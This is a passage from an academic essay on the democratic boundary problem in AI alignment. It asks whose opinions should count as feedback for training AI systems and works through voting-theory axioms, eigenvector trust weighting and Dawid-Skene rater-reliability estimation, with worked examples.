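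This removes the circularity as long as the list of options is fixed. Adding a third policy that harmed group Z would give Z a stake, and replacing policy 1 with something harmless to Y would take Y's stake away, so whoever writes the options helps to choose the voters. Arrhenius recognises control of the agenda as a form of influence, so presumably the people affected should share that control. But somebody has to decide which agendas are possible before anyone can find out who those people are.

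It is also unclear whether having a stake in a decision gives anyone a right to take part in it. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her decision matters greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Arrhenius replies that people can have different kinds and amounts of influence. The woman has a veto, and the suitors may try to sway her with flowers and poems.

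Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, gives the harder case of job candidates, who have a great deal at stake in an appointment but get no seat on the selection committee. They can present their credentials, but Miller objects that calling this "influence" changes the meaning of the word. Candidates can demand only that the committee consider their interests fairly. This seems right, and it means an AI developer may owe people protection without owing them a place among the raters.

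Song adds a practical objection. Each decision affects different people, so each would need a new electorate, and people would probably spend most of their political energy arguing about who may vote.

### Including everyone subject to coercion

Abizadeh prefers a narrower principle based on personal autonomy. He argues that coercion subjects one person to the will of another, so a democratic state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces by letting them take part in making the rules. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, through means that include police dogs, electric wires and deportation. A state therefore has no right to close its borders unilaterally. Foreigners must have a say, either in the border policy itself or in a decision to leave that policy to the state. He concludes that the people of democratic theory is "in principle unbounded".

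How many people this includes depends on what "subject to" means. Miller reports that Ludvig Beckman distinguishes between people a law binds and people against whom institutions can enforce it. Nearly everyone qualifies in the first sense. Arrhenius observes that Sweden's seat-belt law binds him even if he never travels by car, because he could be prosecuted if he did so without a belt. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone on earth, since anyone who went there and broke it could be prosecuted. Miller answers that subjection gives people a claim to vote only when it actually shapes their lives.

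Miller and Abizadeh also disagree about whether a law coerces people if it forbids one option but leaves them plenty of others, as a closed border often does. In Miller's example, Jane tells Peter that she will not have dinner with him if he picks a certain Thai restaurant. Peter can still choose any other restaurant, and Jane has not coerced him. In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, Abizadeh (2010) changes the threat, so that Jane will kill or imprison Peter if he goes there. Peter has as many other restaurants to choose from as before, but Jane is now plainly coercing him. The difference is the threat of force, which states also use to enforce their borders.

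*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* proposes another limit, under which a state owes a democratic say only to people who are involuntarily and indefinitely subject to its coercion. That would presumably rule out tourists. Song doubts that consent can determine who is owed a say, since most citizens never consented to their own state's power.

The principle can also leave out too many people. It would have denied the Danes in Copenhagen a say in Swedish nuclear law, because that law did not bind them. Miller gives the example of a residents' association that plants trees and repaints buildings. It coerces nobody, but a resident should surely be able to join in. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected, and hold that the wider principle of including everyone affected has to supplement the subjection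 principle in any case.

### Keeping to states and stable communities

Song accepts that democracy is more than a voting procedure, and concludes that it should stay within territorial states. Democracy requires political equality, and equality requires institutions that protect rights, some solidarity among members, and representatives who know whom they answer to. Territorial states can supply all of these. A worldwide electorate would dilute each person's voice, and a new electorate for each decision would never last long enough to build trust.

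Miller also argues that although any single vote has losers, each member can expect to be on the winning side more often than not over many votes. If three people form independent opinions on a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely, each person wins unless both of the others disagree, which is three-quarters of the time. In larger groups the figure falls towards one half. But if two people always vote together against the third, the third never wins. Miller therefore wants to draw boundaries around people whose interests are connected, and is willing to redraw them where a permanent majority dominates.

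He also asks whether three things match: who makes a decision, where and to whom it applies, and which questions the group may decide. When a group's decisions harm outsiders, the group could admit them or stop making decisions that apply to them. The second remedy is often easier, but most of the other theorists overlook it.

Existing borders are still a poor guide to who deserves a say. Arrhenius imagines an American referendum on whether to test nuclear weapons in Nevada, where the fallout would harm only Americans, or near the southern border, where it would harm only Mexicans. Americans vote for the border, and a rule that gives each state's decisions to its own citizens provides no grounds to object. Miller's approach does, because the decision affects people far beyond those who made it. Song also gives some weight to the claims of outsiders, but she gives priority to territorial boundaries.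 Neither approach relies on the border alone, and existing borders cannot settle disputes about where those borders should be.

### One chatbot in three countries

The choice between these answers can decide how an AI system behaves. In a hypothetical case, a company in country A offers a medical chatbot in countries A, B and C. Its raters must judge whether the chatbot should tell seriously ill patients plainly that they will probably die, or lead up to it gradually. The chatbot has 1 million users in A, 2 million in B and 3 million in C. Plain answers are preferred by 80 percent of users in A, 55 percent in B and 30 percent in C. People in A and B choose to use the chatbot, while in C the public health service gives appointments only to patients who have consulted the chatbot first. All the current raters live in A and share the typical views of users there.

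| Answer to the boundary problem | Who supplies feedback | Share preferring plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| The group defines itself | The current raters, plus anyone they choose to admit | 80% |
| Everyone affected, counting users only | Users in all three countries | 47% |
| Everyone possibly affected | Virtually everyone in the world | Unknown |
| Everyone subject to coercion | Patients in C | 30% |
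| Existing states | A separate group of raters in each country | 80% in A, 55% in B, 30% in C |

Weighting people by how much they have at stake changes the figures again. If users in C have twice as much at stake as the others because they cannot go elsewhere, the 47 percent drops to 41 percent. Counting only users is also hard to defend, because a frank prognosis matters to patients' families and doctors too.

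The coercion principle does not fit this case well. The health service in C requires patients to use the chatbot, but the company does not force anyone to use it. Those patients have a claim against the health service, which could meet it by dropping the requirement, and the company might owe them nothing more than it owes its other users.

Separate groups for each country work better here than they do for nuclear tests. The company could train a different reward model for each country, and users in A would lose nothing if patients in C heard bad news gradually. It could also ask each patient how they want to hear bad news, which would satisfy the 30 percent in C who want plain answers. But no patient should be able to decide alone what the chatbot advises about antibiotics, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that cross borders and affect people who never use the chatbot.

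None of these groups is an obvious choice for questions of fact, such as drug doses, which Coyne would leave to people with the relevant knowledge. Arrhenius notes that people who value democracy because it finds the truth would include voters for their competence, whether or not the decision affects them. They can draw on a result by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If three independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 65 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 35 percent of the time, so adding judges makes the group less accurate.

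### Leaving the question to the AI system

Baum argues that designers cannot leave the AI system to work out whose views should count. He grants that a process for combining people's views can take up that question once it is running, but how it does so depends on how somebody set it up. Similarly, American women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

Taken strictly, Baum's argument rules out only delegation without a starting rule. If designers write no rule, circumstances determine one, as they did for the chatbot Tay, which learned from whoever happened to write to it. But designers could name a first group of raters and let it choose later members, or let a model choose them by a stated test. Either approach would delegate much of the decision, and the argument does not show that this is incoherent.

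The first group does not always determine the last one. Under the simplest circular rule, Ada and Ben's weights stayed at 3 to 1 for ever. A different rule could move Ada's share halfway towards 50 percent in each round. If she starts at 75 percent, her share falls to 62.5 and then to about 56. If she starts at 25 percent, it rises to 37.5 and then to about 44. Both runs approach equal weights whatever the starting weights, but only because the designers wrote equal weights into the rule. Baum's conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form, since designers still have to choose something, though it may be the rule and not the group.

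Arrhenius's reply to Whelan suggests another kind of delegation. Once designers have a theory of which interests matter, finding out who has those interests at stake is largely a factual task. An AI system could do this, and might do it better than people can. The designers would still have to supply the theory, or at least a standard for judging theories.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) delegates far more than this, but it also has a starting group. He designed it for an AI system powerful enough to take over the world. In Baum's account, the system would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as the system itself, rather than adopt anyone's present values. Yudkowsky chose all of humankind as the group whose wishes the system should extrapolate. He thought this was fair because programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger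 than anyone else". He also wanted the system to imagine people developing together rather than alone, because he thought that living with others would help to make them nicer. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent.

Fairness is a good reason not to give programmers more votes than anyone else, but it does not explain why only humans should vote, because "anyone else" already assumes a list of who could have a vote. A possible defense is that the list hardly matters because wiser humans would give other beings whatever consideration they deserve. This depends heavily on reflection improving people's values, and Baum doubts that it always does. He gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

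The choice could also determine who comes to exist. In a poll that Baum cites, most Americans opposed a range of human enhancement technologies. If humanity still opposed them after reflection, a system that followed its wishes might prevent enhanced "posthumans" from existing. A system that gave posthumans standing in advance would weigh their interest in existing against that opposition.

Even "all humans" is contentious. Baum asks whether the group should include murderers and psychopaths, who could corrupt the result. But excluding them requires defining them, and ideas of madness have changed greatly over time.

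### Children, future people, animals and machines

About a quarter of all people are under 15, and elections exclude them because they supposedly lack the competence to vote. Arrhenius treats competence as a separate boundary problem, with age as a rough substitute for knowledge and rationality. Baum thinks the exclusion may do little harm if parents have standing, since parents invest heavily in their children. But parents can't stand in for their children when the two disagree. If a 14-year-old asks the medical chatbot about contraception, her parents may want a different answer from the one she needs.

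Future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive, but none of them can answer a survey. If only living people have standing, the future counts only as much as they care about it, and researchers cannot say how much that is. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that found yearly discount rates from −6 percent to infinity. At −6 percent, a harm next year counts slightly more than the same harm today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing.

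Designers could appoint proxies to speak for future people, but then they must choose the proxies. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that there is no problem, because we cannot affect people who live several generations from now. If he is wrong, the circularity in the affected-interests principle is worse for future people. Present decisions influence which people are born, so nobody can list the future people with a stake in a decision before it is made.

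Baum worries that farm robots that learn their values from humans alone could continue the mistreatment of livestock, or make it worse if the indifference of managers replaced the sympathy of farmhands. Robots that also learned from the animals might treat them better, and in the extreme case might set them free. But a cow cannot compare two responses. Designers would have to infer its wishes from its behaviour or from brain scans without knowing what it is like to be a cow, so they would hold much of the power. Although farmers control livestock by force, Abizadeh's coercion principle gives animals limited help because it protects autonomy, by which he means the ability to set and pursue projects of one's own.

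The law professor F. Patrick Hubbard would grant legal standing to AI systems that can interact in complex ways, are conscious of themselves and can pursue the benefit of a group. Baum thinks the bar for moral standing should, if anything, be lower. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody should build machines that would deserve standing. AI feedback already gives weight to a model's judgments, but it does not give the model standing, because developers use these judgments to predict human ones at lower cost than collecting them and need not suppose that the model has any interests.

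If some AI systems did have standing, copying would make equal votes unworkable. Suppose 1,000 people prefer gentle answers and one digital mind prefers blunt ones. Its owner makes copies until there are 3,000 of it, and every person and every copy judges the same pair of answers once. Blunt answers now outweigh gentle ones 3 to 1, which in the earlier example of Ada and Ben was enough to make the trained system blunt 90 percent of the time. The affected-interests principle would not prevent this. If each copy has interests, it has a real stake in the outcome, so the voters the owner created are legitimate.

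Baum writes that denying AI systems a vote merely because they would outvote humans would be like apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. But giving them votes could give them control of the whole process. Giving one vote to each original mind and none to its copies would encourage owners to make trivial variations and call them originals. Personhood credentials would not help much either, because the issuer must be able to tell whether an applicant has enrolled before, and two fresh copies of the same mind would answer every question the same way.

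## Rules by which members decide who is a member

Once designers have decided whose opinions to ask, they still need a rule that turns those opinions into a list of members. Economists and philosophers call this the problem of group identification. They assume a given society in which everyone has a view about who belongs to some smaller group, so they set aside Whelan's regress. These results fit a pool of candidate raters fairly well, but the results are theoretical, and the developers discussed earlier choose raters themselves without asking raters about one another.

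Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, started from disputes in which somebody has to draw the line. Israel's Law of Return lets Jews become citizens, which requires a decision about who is a Jew. If Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples, somebody must first determine who is a Sikh. Write $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$ for the society and $J_i\subseteq N$ for the people whom person $i$ considers members, who may or may not include $i$. A collective identity function takes all these sets and returns one group:

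$$J(J_1,\dots,J_n)\subseteq N$$

In the terms used so far, it is a recognition rule whose only inputs are the candidates' opinions of one another and of themselves. Suppose five candidates hold these opinions:

| Person | Accepts | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | everyone |
| 2 | 1, 2 | everyone |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 4 | everyone | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 1, 2 | 4 |

Four rules that all sound fair produce four different groups:

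| Rule | Members |
|---|---|
| Start with those whom everyone accepts, then add people who claim membership and whom all current members accept | 1, 2 |
| Include anyone whom a majority of the five accepts | 1, 2, 3 |
| Include anyone who claims membership | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Start with those whom everyone accepts, then keep adding anyone whom at least one current member accepts | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Person 3 claims membership and has person 1's support, but under the strictest rule, person 2's objection is enough to keep person 3 out. Under the most generous rule, person 1 brings in person 3, who brings in person 4, who brings in person 5. Person 5 becomes a member even though only person 4 considers person 5 a member and person 5 does not claim to be one.

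### The case for self-declaration

Kasher and Rubinstein asked which rules satisfy five conditions, or axioms:

- Consensus: a person whom everyone accepts is a member, and a person whom nobody accepts is not.
- Symmetry: if two people hold matching opinions and everyone else holds matching opinions about them, both are members or neither is.
- Monotonicity: nobody loses membership because someone starts accepting them, or gains it because someone stops.
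- Independence: if opinions about a person stay the same, and so does everybody else's status, then that person's status stays the same.
- The liberal principle: if at least one person claims membership, the group is not empty, and if at least one person disclaims it, the group is not the whole society.

They proved that only self-declaration satisfies all five. This is surprising, because no axiom makes a person's own claim decisive. The liberal principle comes closest, but it only rules out two extreme results. The proof runs by contradiction:

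1. Suppose a rule satisfies the axioms but leaves out Cara, who claims membership.
2. Let everybody else stop accepting Cara. By monotonicity she is still out. Call the group that the rule now returns $M$.
3. Replace all the opinions with new ones, in which Cara and each member of $M$ accept only themselves and everybody else accepts nobody. Consensus keeps out everyone except Cara and the members of $M$. Symmetry gives Cara and the members of $M$ the same status, and the liberal principle forbids an empty group, so they are all in.
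4. Compare steps 2 and 3. In both, Cara is the only person who accepts Cara, and everybody else has the same status. Independence therefore requires her status to be the same, but she is out in step 2 and in at step 3.

The mirror image of this argument shows that the rule cannot include anyone who disclaims membership.

The other three rules in the example must each break an axiom. Majority rule breaks the liberal principle when a single person claims membership and everyone rejects everyone else, because the group is then empty. The one-sponsor rule breaks the same principle in the example itself, since all five people are members even though person 5 disclaims membership. The strictest rule breaks independence because person 3 could become a member by no longer accepting person 2. Only person 1 would then have everyone's approval at the start, and person 1 accepts both 2 and 3, who both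 claim membership, so both would join.

Kasher and Rubinstein offered five more rules to show that none of their axioms was redundant. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"*, found that two of these examples fail. One, meant to break only consensus, admits the people who claim membership if their number is odd and everybody else if it is even. But if nobody claims membership, the number is zero, which is even, so the rule admits the whole society and breaks the liberal principle too. Neither example can be replaced, because symmetry, independence and the liberal principle together imply both consensus and monotonicity. The proof starts with the case where nobody accepts anyone as a member. Symmetry then means the rule must admit everyone or no one, and the liberal principle rules out admitting everyone. The rest of the proof adds one accepted person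 at a time.

Anyone who dislikes self-declaration has to reject symmetry, independence or the liberal principle, since giving up consensus or monotonicity does not help. For a filter meant to keep bots out of a pool of raters, the liberal principle is the obvious one to reject. A bot can claim to be human as easily as a human can, and if only bots have applied, the right group is empty. Kasher and Rubinstein thought that fairness might require some self-determination in political groups but not in professional ones. They described their work as a purely logical exercise, which lets a critic of self-declaration identify the axiom they disagree with. *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems* (Fioravanti and Tohmé, 2019) replaces the liberal principle with limits on each person's sphere of influence. Some of these replacements lead to other rules, and one leads to an impossibility.

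### Dictators and oligarchs

Small changes to the question can give much less liberal answers. Suppose everyone agrees that the group includes some people in the society but not all of them, and the rule must respect this. Suppose also that a person's status depends only on opinions about that person, which is a stricter form of independence. Kasher and Rubinstein show that the only rules that also satisfy consensus are then dictatorships, in which one fixed person's opinion decides who belongs.

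Majority rule and self-declaration both fail because they can admit everyone even when each person would leave somebody out. Suppose three people's lists of members are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. Each person appears on two of the three lists, so majority rule admits all three. Self-declaration might also admit all three, since each could claim membership.

A developer with a fixed number of places for raters has a similar problem, but can avoid it without appointing a dictator. In *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, Samet and Schmeidler (1998) point out that strict independence is unreasonable for a committee of fixed size, since whether a candidate deserves a seat depends on how good the others are. Approval voting, which gives the seats to the candidates with the most approvals, doesn't satisfy independence but works well.

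Kasher and Rubinstein's third theorem concerns sorting a society into any number of classes. Consensus and independence, restated for pairs of people, allow only oligarchies, in which two people belong to the same class if and only if every member of some fixed subgroup thinks they do. Majority rule fails because its answers can be inconsistent. If one person puts all three people together, a second puts only 1 and 2 together, and a third puts only 2 and 3 together, then majorities put 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 but keep 1 and 3 apart. Putting 1 and 3 together anyway would make the classes consistent but violate independence.

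### Consent rules

Between self-declaration and majority rule lies a range of compromises. Samet and Schmeidler observe that in most liberal democracies a person can't become a candidate for high office merely by wanting to, but needs only a modest number of supporters, far short of a majority. In the version published in 2003, Samet and Schmeidler call rules of this kind consent rules. Cho and Saporiti (2015), in *Incentives, Fairness, and Efficiency in Group Identification*, define them with two quotas, $s$ and $t$:

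- A person who claims membership is in if at least $s$ people accept them, counting themselves.
- A person who disclaims membership is out if at least $t$ people reject them, counting themselves.

The quotas must satisfy $s+t\le n+2$. If they were any larger, some people could get in only by saying that they did not belong. With five people the sum can be at most 7, and different quotas reproduce all four groups in the example:

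| $s$ | $t$ | Members | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Self-declaration |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Majority rule |
| 5 | 1 | 1, 2 | Unanimity |
| 2 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Easy to enter, hard to refuse |

In the last row, person 5 wants to stay out, but only four people reject 5 and the quota is five.

Samet and Schmeidler derive the rules with equal quotas from four axioms: strict independence, a form of monotonicity, symmetry and duality. Symmetry here means that people's names make no difference. Duality means that the division is the same whether people are asked who is in or who is out. Without duality, the two quotas can differ.

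Consent rules also have a practical advantage. Cho and Saporiti prove that they are the only rules satisfying this kind of symmetry under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting their opinions. A vote about Ben affects only Ben's status, and only in the direction of the vote, so a voter has no reason to lie. (Their result assumes that each voter judges every person's membership separately. It would not cover voters who admit newcomers for their expected support on other questions.)

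Samet and Schmeidler then ask whether a group could have the right to define itself. Letting Hobbits decide who is a Hobbit seems circular, and Samet and Schmeidler suggest two ways to make the idea precise. The first requires that outsiders cannot change the result by changing their opinions about insiders. Majority rule fails this test in the five-person example, because 4 is an outsider and could expel 3 by no longer accepting 3. The second requires that the same people qualify as Hobbits and as definers of Hobbits when the same rule picks out both. Majority rule fails this test too, because the members are 1, 2 and 3, but the people who accept a majority of the five, and so count as definers, are 1, 3 and 4.

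Self-declaration is the only rule that satisfies monotonicity, duality and strict independence together with either requirement. The group's right to define itself then amounts to each person's right to say whether they belong.

This conclusion depends heavily on strict independence. Samet and Schmeidler acknowledge that the axiom excludes any rule that uses opinions to choose judges and then lets the judges decide about everyone else. A loop in which accepted raters help choose the next raters is such a rule, so the theorem does not apply to it.

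### Members who admit members

The one-sponsor rule in the example comes from earlier work by Kasher, who wanted a method based on fairness alone, with every opinion counting equally at the start. It begins with the people whom everyone accepts:

$$K_0=\{\,i: i\in J_k \text{ for all } k\in N\,\}$$

It then adds everyone whom at least one member accepts, and repeats this until the group stops growing:

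$$K_t=K_{t-1}\cup\{\,i: i\in J_k \text{ for some } k\in K_{t-1}\,\}$$

Kasher called the starting set the "incontrovertible core". *Procedural Group Identification* (Dimitrov, Sung and Xu, 2003) explains that one sponsor is enough because each new member may bring a new view of what membership means, and the group should reflect the full diversity of these views.

Under this method, one member can admit a newcomer even if every other member objects. Junker (2022), in *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification*, notes that the resulting group is therefore often either very large or empty. In the five-person example, one person could change the result from five members to none. If person 5 stopped accepting 1 and 2, nobody would have everyone's approval, and the group would be empty. Majority rule would still select 1, 2 and 3.

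The method also rewards lying. Person 1 thinks that 1, 2 and 3 belong, but gets a group that also includes 4 and 5. By pretending to reject 3, person 1 would break the chain at its first link and leave only 1 and 2. In person 1's opinion, that group has one mistake (leaving out 3) instead of two (including 4 and 5).

Requiring all current members to agree avoids runaway growth, but it gives the founders permanent control. Junker points out that the process then ends after at most two stages. Any founder can permanently keep someone out, and anyone whom all the founders accept gets in at once if they claim membership, so the opinions of people who join at the second stage never matter.

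Junker also studies a looser version that requires agreement only from those who joined in the previous round. Suppose person 2 accepted 3 as well. Then 3 would join under either version. The strict process would stop there because the founders, 1 and 2, reject 4, but under the looser version 3 alone would then admit 4. The looser version gives newcomers real influence, but the group can move away from what its founders intended.

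All these methods need a seed, an initial set of members, and fairness does not determine which one to use. Kasher and Rubinstein considered starting from everyone who claims membership instead of everyone with unanimous approval, and admitted that it was hard to justify one over the other. Dimitrov and colleagues show that the choice can change the result, using an example with three people. Person 1 accepts 1 and 2, person 2 accepts 2 and 3, and person 3 accepts only 2. Starting from unanimous approval gives {2}, which grows to {2,3}. Starting from self-declaration gives {1,2}, which grows to include all three. They also found a set of axioms for each procedure, which explains how the two differ but leaves open which axioms to accept.

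Whether the seed matters depends on who accepts whom. In the five-person example, a chain of acceptances connects every person to every other, so any seed with at least one member grows to include all five. In the three-person example, only person 1 accepts person 1, so person 1 can belong only by being in the seed. Similarly, a classifier that learns who is human from the sources it has already accepted could presumably never accept a kind of person whom none of those sources resembled.

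### Weights from a circular definition

A rule can also give people different weights instead of sorting them into members and non-members. PageRank, the method on which Sergey Brin and Larry Page built Google, does this for web pages, defining a page as important if important pages link to it. Linear algebra can resolve the apparent circularity. Every page starts with the same credit and passes credit to the pages it links to, and this step repeats until the proportions stop changing.

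Applied to people, let $A_{ji}$ be 1 if person $j$ accepts person $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $x_i$ should then satisfy

$$\lambda x_i=\sum_j A_{ji}\,x_j$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the total from growing. A list of weights that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector, and the one with the largest $\lambda$ is the principal eigenvector. Each person's weight is proportional to the combined weight of the people who accept them.

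Here a person who accepts many others gives away more credit than a person who accepts few. PageRank instead makes each page divide a fixed amount of credit among its links. For the five candidates the two versions give similar results:

| Person | Full credit to everyone accepted | Fixed credit, shared out equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 32.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 20.9% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 5.7% |
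| 5 | 3.3% | 1.1% |

The order is the same, and neither result depends on how much credit each person starts with, again because chains of acceptance connect all five. Such calculations seem to produce weights for raters without anyone having to choose them, and some methods that estimate raters' reliability from their agreement use related mathematics.

In his blog post *Eigenmorality* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies the idea to ethics by defining a moral person as one who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. People gain credit by cooperating with others, and gain more if those others already have a lot of it. His student Singer-Clark tried this in *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players* (2014), using computer programs that repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other.

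They used two scales. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst anyone can do to another player is withhold cooperation, so being kind to a villain never loses a player credit. On a scale from −1 to 1, players can earn credit by being unkind to villains. The program that always cooperated ranked first on the first scale and below the median on the second. The program that never cooperated ranked last on both.

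### The 98 and the 2

Aaronson himself describes a case where both scales go badly wrong. In a society of 100 people, 98 are always kind to each other and cruel to the other 2, whom they recognise by some trivial feature such as a long nose. The 2 are kind to each other and cruel to the 98. He reports that both scales rate the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil.

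The arithmetic is short. Count everyone as cooperating with themselves, and start everyone with one unit of credit. On the 0-to-1 scale, each member of the majority has 98 units after one round, and each member of the minority has 2. Every later round multiplies the majority's credit by 98 again and the minority's by 2, so after $t$ rounds the minority's share of all credit is

$$\frac{1}{1+49^{\,t+1}}$$

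The minority's share is 2 percent at the start, about 0.04 percent after one round and less than 0.001 percent after two. The principal eigenvector gives the minority zero. On the scale from −1 to 1, it instead gives every member of the majority the same positive score and every member of the minority the negative of that score.

Another rule gives each person a fixed amount of credit to share out, as in PageRank. Each group's credit then circulates only within that group. If everybody starts equal, the minority keeps its 2 percent of the credit forever. But a minority that started with 30 percent would keep 30 percent, just as Ada and Ben kept their starting weights under the simplest circular rule.

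The results diverge further if a few people in the majority come to trust the minority. Suppose the same society is a network in which people pass credit to those they trust, and 10 of the 98 come to trust everyone while the 2 still trust only each other. If people give full credit to everyone they trust, the minority ends with about 0.2 percent of the credit. If each person instead divides a fixed amount among those they trust, a little credit passes to the minority in every round and none comes back, so the minority eventually holds all of it.

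Brin and Page encountered such traps on the web, where some pages link only to each other. They dealt with this by spreading part of the credit evenly over all pages in every round. When 15 percent is spread this way, the minority ends with about 3 percent of the credit, however it was divided at the start. The designer's choice of equality replaces the seed, as it did in the rule that drew Ada and Ben towards equal weights.

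Aaronson reports an objection from Rebecca Goldstein's book *Plato at the Googleplex*, in which Plato visits present-day America. A Google programmer tells him that PageRank has solved the problem of justice. The programmer's method is to collect millions of moral judgments, along with people's opinions of each other's judgment, and trust the people whom trustworthy people trust. Plato leads him to see that PageRank has several versions, and that choosing one is already a moral choice.

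The case of the 98 and the 2 supports Plato's point. The minority gets no weight, proportional weight or all the weight, depending on how the designer chose to pass credit among members. A designer who switched versions because one gave the minority no weight would be relying on a view about minorities that did not come from the calculation.

Aaronson agrees that no such method can be the ultimate ground of morality. He replies that Google has the same limitation, since its engineers need some prior idea of importance to design and evaluate their rankings, but is still useful. He suggests that a network of trust might improve on ordinary voting, for example by turning expert consensus into policy faster. He also expects it to give a hated minority more influence if respected members of the majority take its side.

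This last hope also depends on the version. In the example with full credit, the 10 tolerant people raise the minority's share to only a tenth of what it would be if everyone had one vote. The minority's members would not count equally with the others until 96 of the 98 trusted them. They would do better if the tolerant people were unusually well trusted, as Aaronson has in mind.

His reply is convincing where people can check the results by other means. Users can tell whether Google found the page they wanted, and a developer can check trusted raters' answers about drug doses against the medical evidence. The reply is much less convincing about whose values should count, because there the developer has no separate answer to compare with the weights. Aaronson's readers made the related point that his measure of morality cannot distinguish a crime syndicate that the majority hates for its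 crimes from an equally large ethnic group that the majority hates for being different. He proposes recording who turned hostile first, and why. That would probably help, but it requires information that the cooperation matrix does not contain.

He also considers letting the network choose its own formula. In the post he warns that this risks an infinite regress, much like Whelan's. He is more hopeful in a reply to a reader's comment, where he suggests that once the system was running, the experts it currently recognised could agree on changes to it, much as the American constitution provides for its own amendment. Such changes might perhaps need a higher threshold than ordinary decisions. The regress would then stop at the first version of the formula, which somebody would have to choose without the network's help. That version would determine who counted as an expert when the first change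 was considered.

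## Weighting raters by their agreement with one another

A developer can weight raters without asking them about one another, as long as several of them judge the same comparisons. The standard method defines reliable raters as those who usually give the right answer, and the right answer as the one reliable raters tend to give, which is circular in much the same way as the eigenvector rules. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, to estimate how often each observer made mistakes when nobody knew the true facts. The method works well on questions that have a right answer, but it can go badly wrong when raters disagree because they want different things.

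### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Suppose three raters answer the same two-option questions. Rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, and the raters make their mistakes independently. Let $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 1 for a rater who is always right and 0 for one who guesses. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra shows that their rate of agreement $g_{ij}$ satisfies $2g_{ij}-1 = a_i a_j$. Three pairs of raters give three equations, so

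$$a_1^2 = \frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}$$

If raters 1 and 2 agree 74 percent of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66 percent, and 2 and 3 agree 62 percent, then $a_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$. Rater 1 is therefore right 90 percent of the time, and the same calculation gives 80 percent for rater 2 and 70 percent for rater 3.

Estimating raters' accuracy from their agreement requires two assumptions. The first is that raters are usually right, because when they choose between two responses, accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent produce the same agreement rates as 90, 80 and 70 percent. The second is that their mistakes are independent. If two raters agree because they share a taste, the formula gives both a higher estimated accuracy.

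For larger groups, the Dawid-Skene method repeats two steps. It typically starts from the majority's answers and estimates each rater's accuracy against them (the maximisation step). It then uses those accuracies to recalculate how probable each answer is (the expectation step). Suppose a rater with 90 percent accuracy picks the left option and one with 60 percent accuracy picks the right. The chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if left is correct and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 if right is correct. If both options were equally likely beforehand, left is now six times as likely as right, at 86 percent. Weighting each rater's vote by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of being right, and adding up the votes gives the same result. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight. A negative weight makes sense for questions of fact, because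 such a rater's answer is evidence for the opposite one.

Weighting raters by their agreement can greatly improve accuracy on factual questions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of them adversarial, with three labelling each item. Majority voting recovered the true label 81.2 percent of the time, compared with 88.2 percent for Dawid-Skene. Without the adversarial raters, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The advantage grew to about 9 points or more when raters missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms, because Dawid-Skene estimates a separate error rate for each kind of case, which majority voting cannot do.

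### Applying the method to preferences

Huang and colleagues use Dawid-Skene on preferences in a research method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Each rater's answer becomes +1 (the first response is better), −1 (the second is better) or 0 (a tie). For each rater $j$, RGPO estimates a confusion matrix, a three-by-three table with the entries

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = P(\text{rater } j \text{ answers } k \mid \text{the true preference is } t)$$

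The table can capture habits that a single accuracy figure would miss, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is hard. Let $y_{ij}$ be rater $j$'s answer to comparison $i$, and $\rho_t$ the share of comparisons whose true preference is $t$. The expectation step calculates the probability that the true preference for comparison $i$ is $t$:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\rho_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \rho_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

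The maximisation step uses these probabilities as fractional counts to update each table, and sets $\rho_t$ to the average of $\gamma_{it}$:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=k} \gamma_{it}}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

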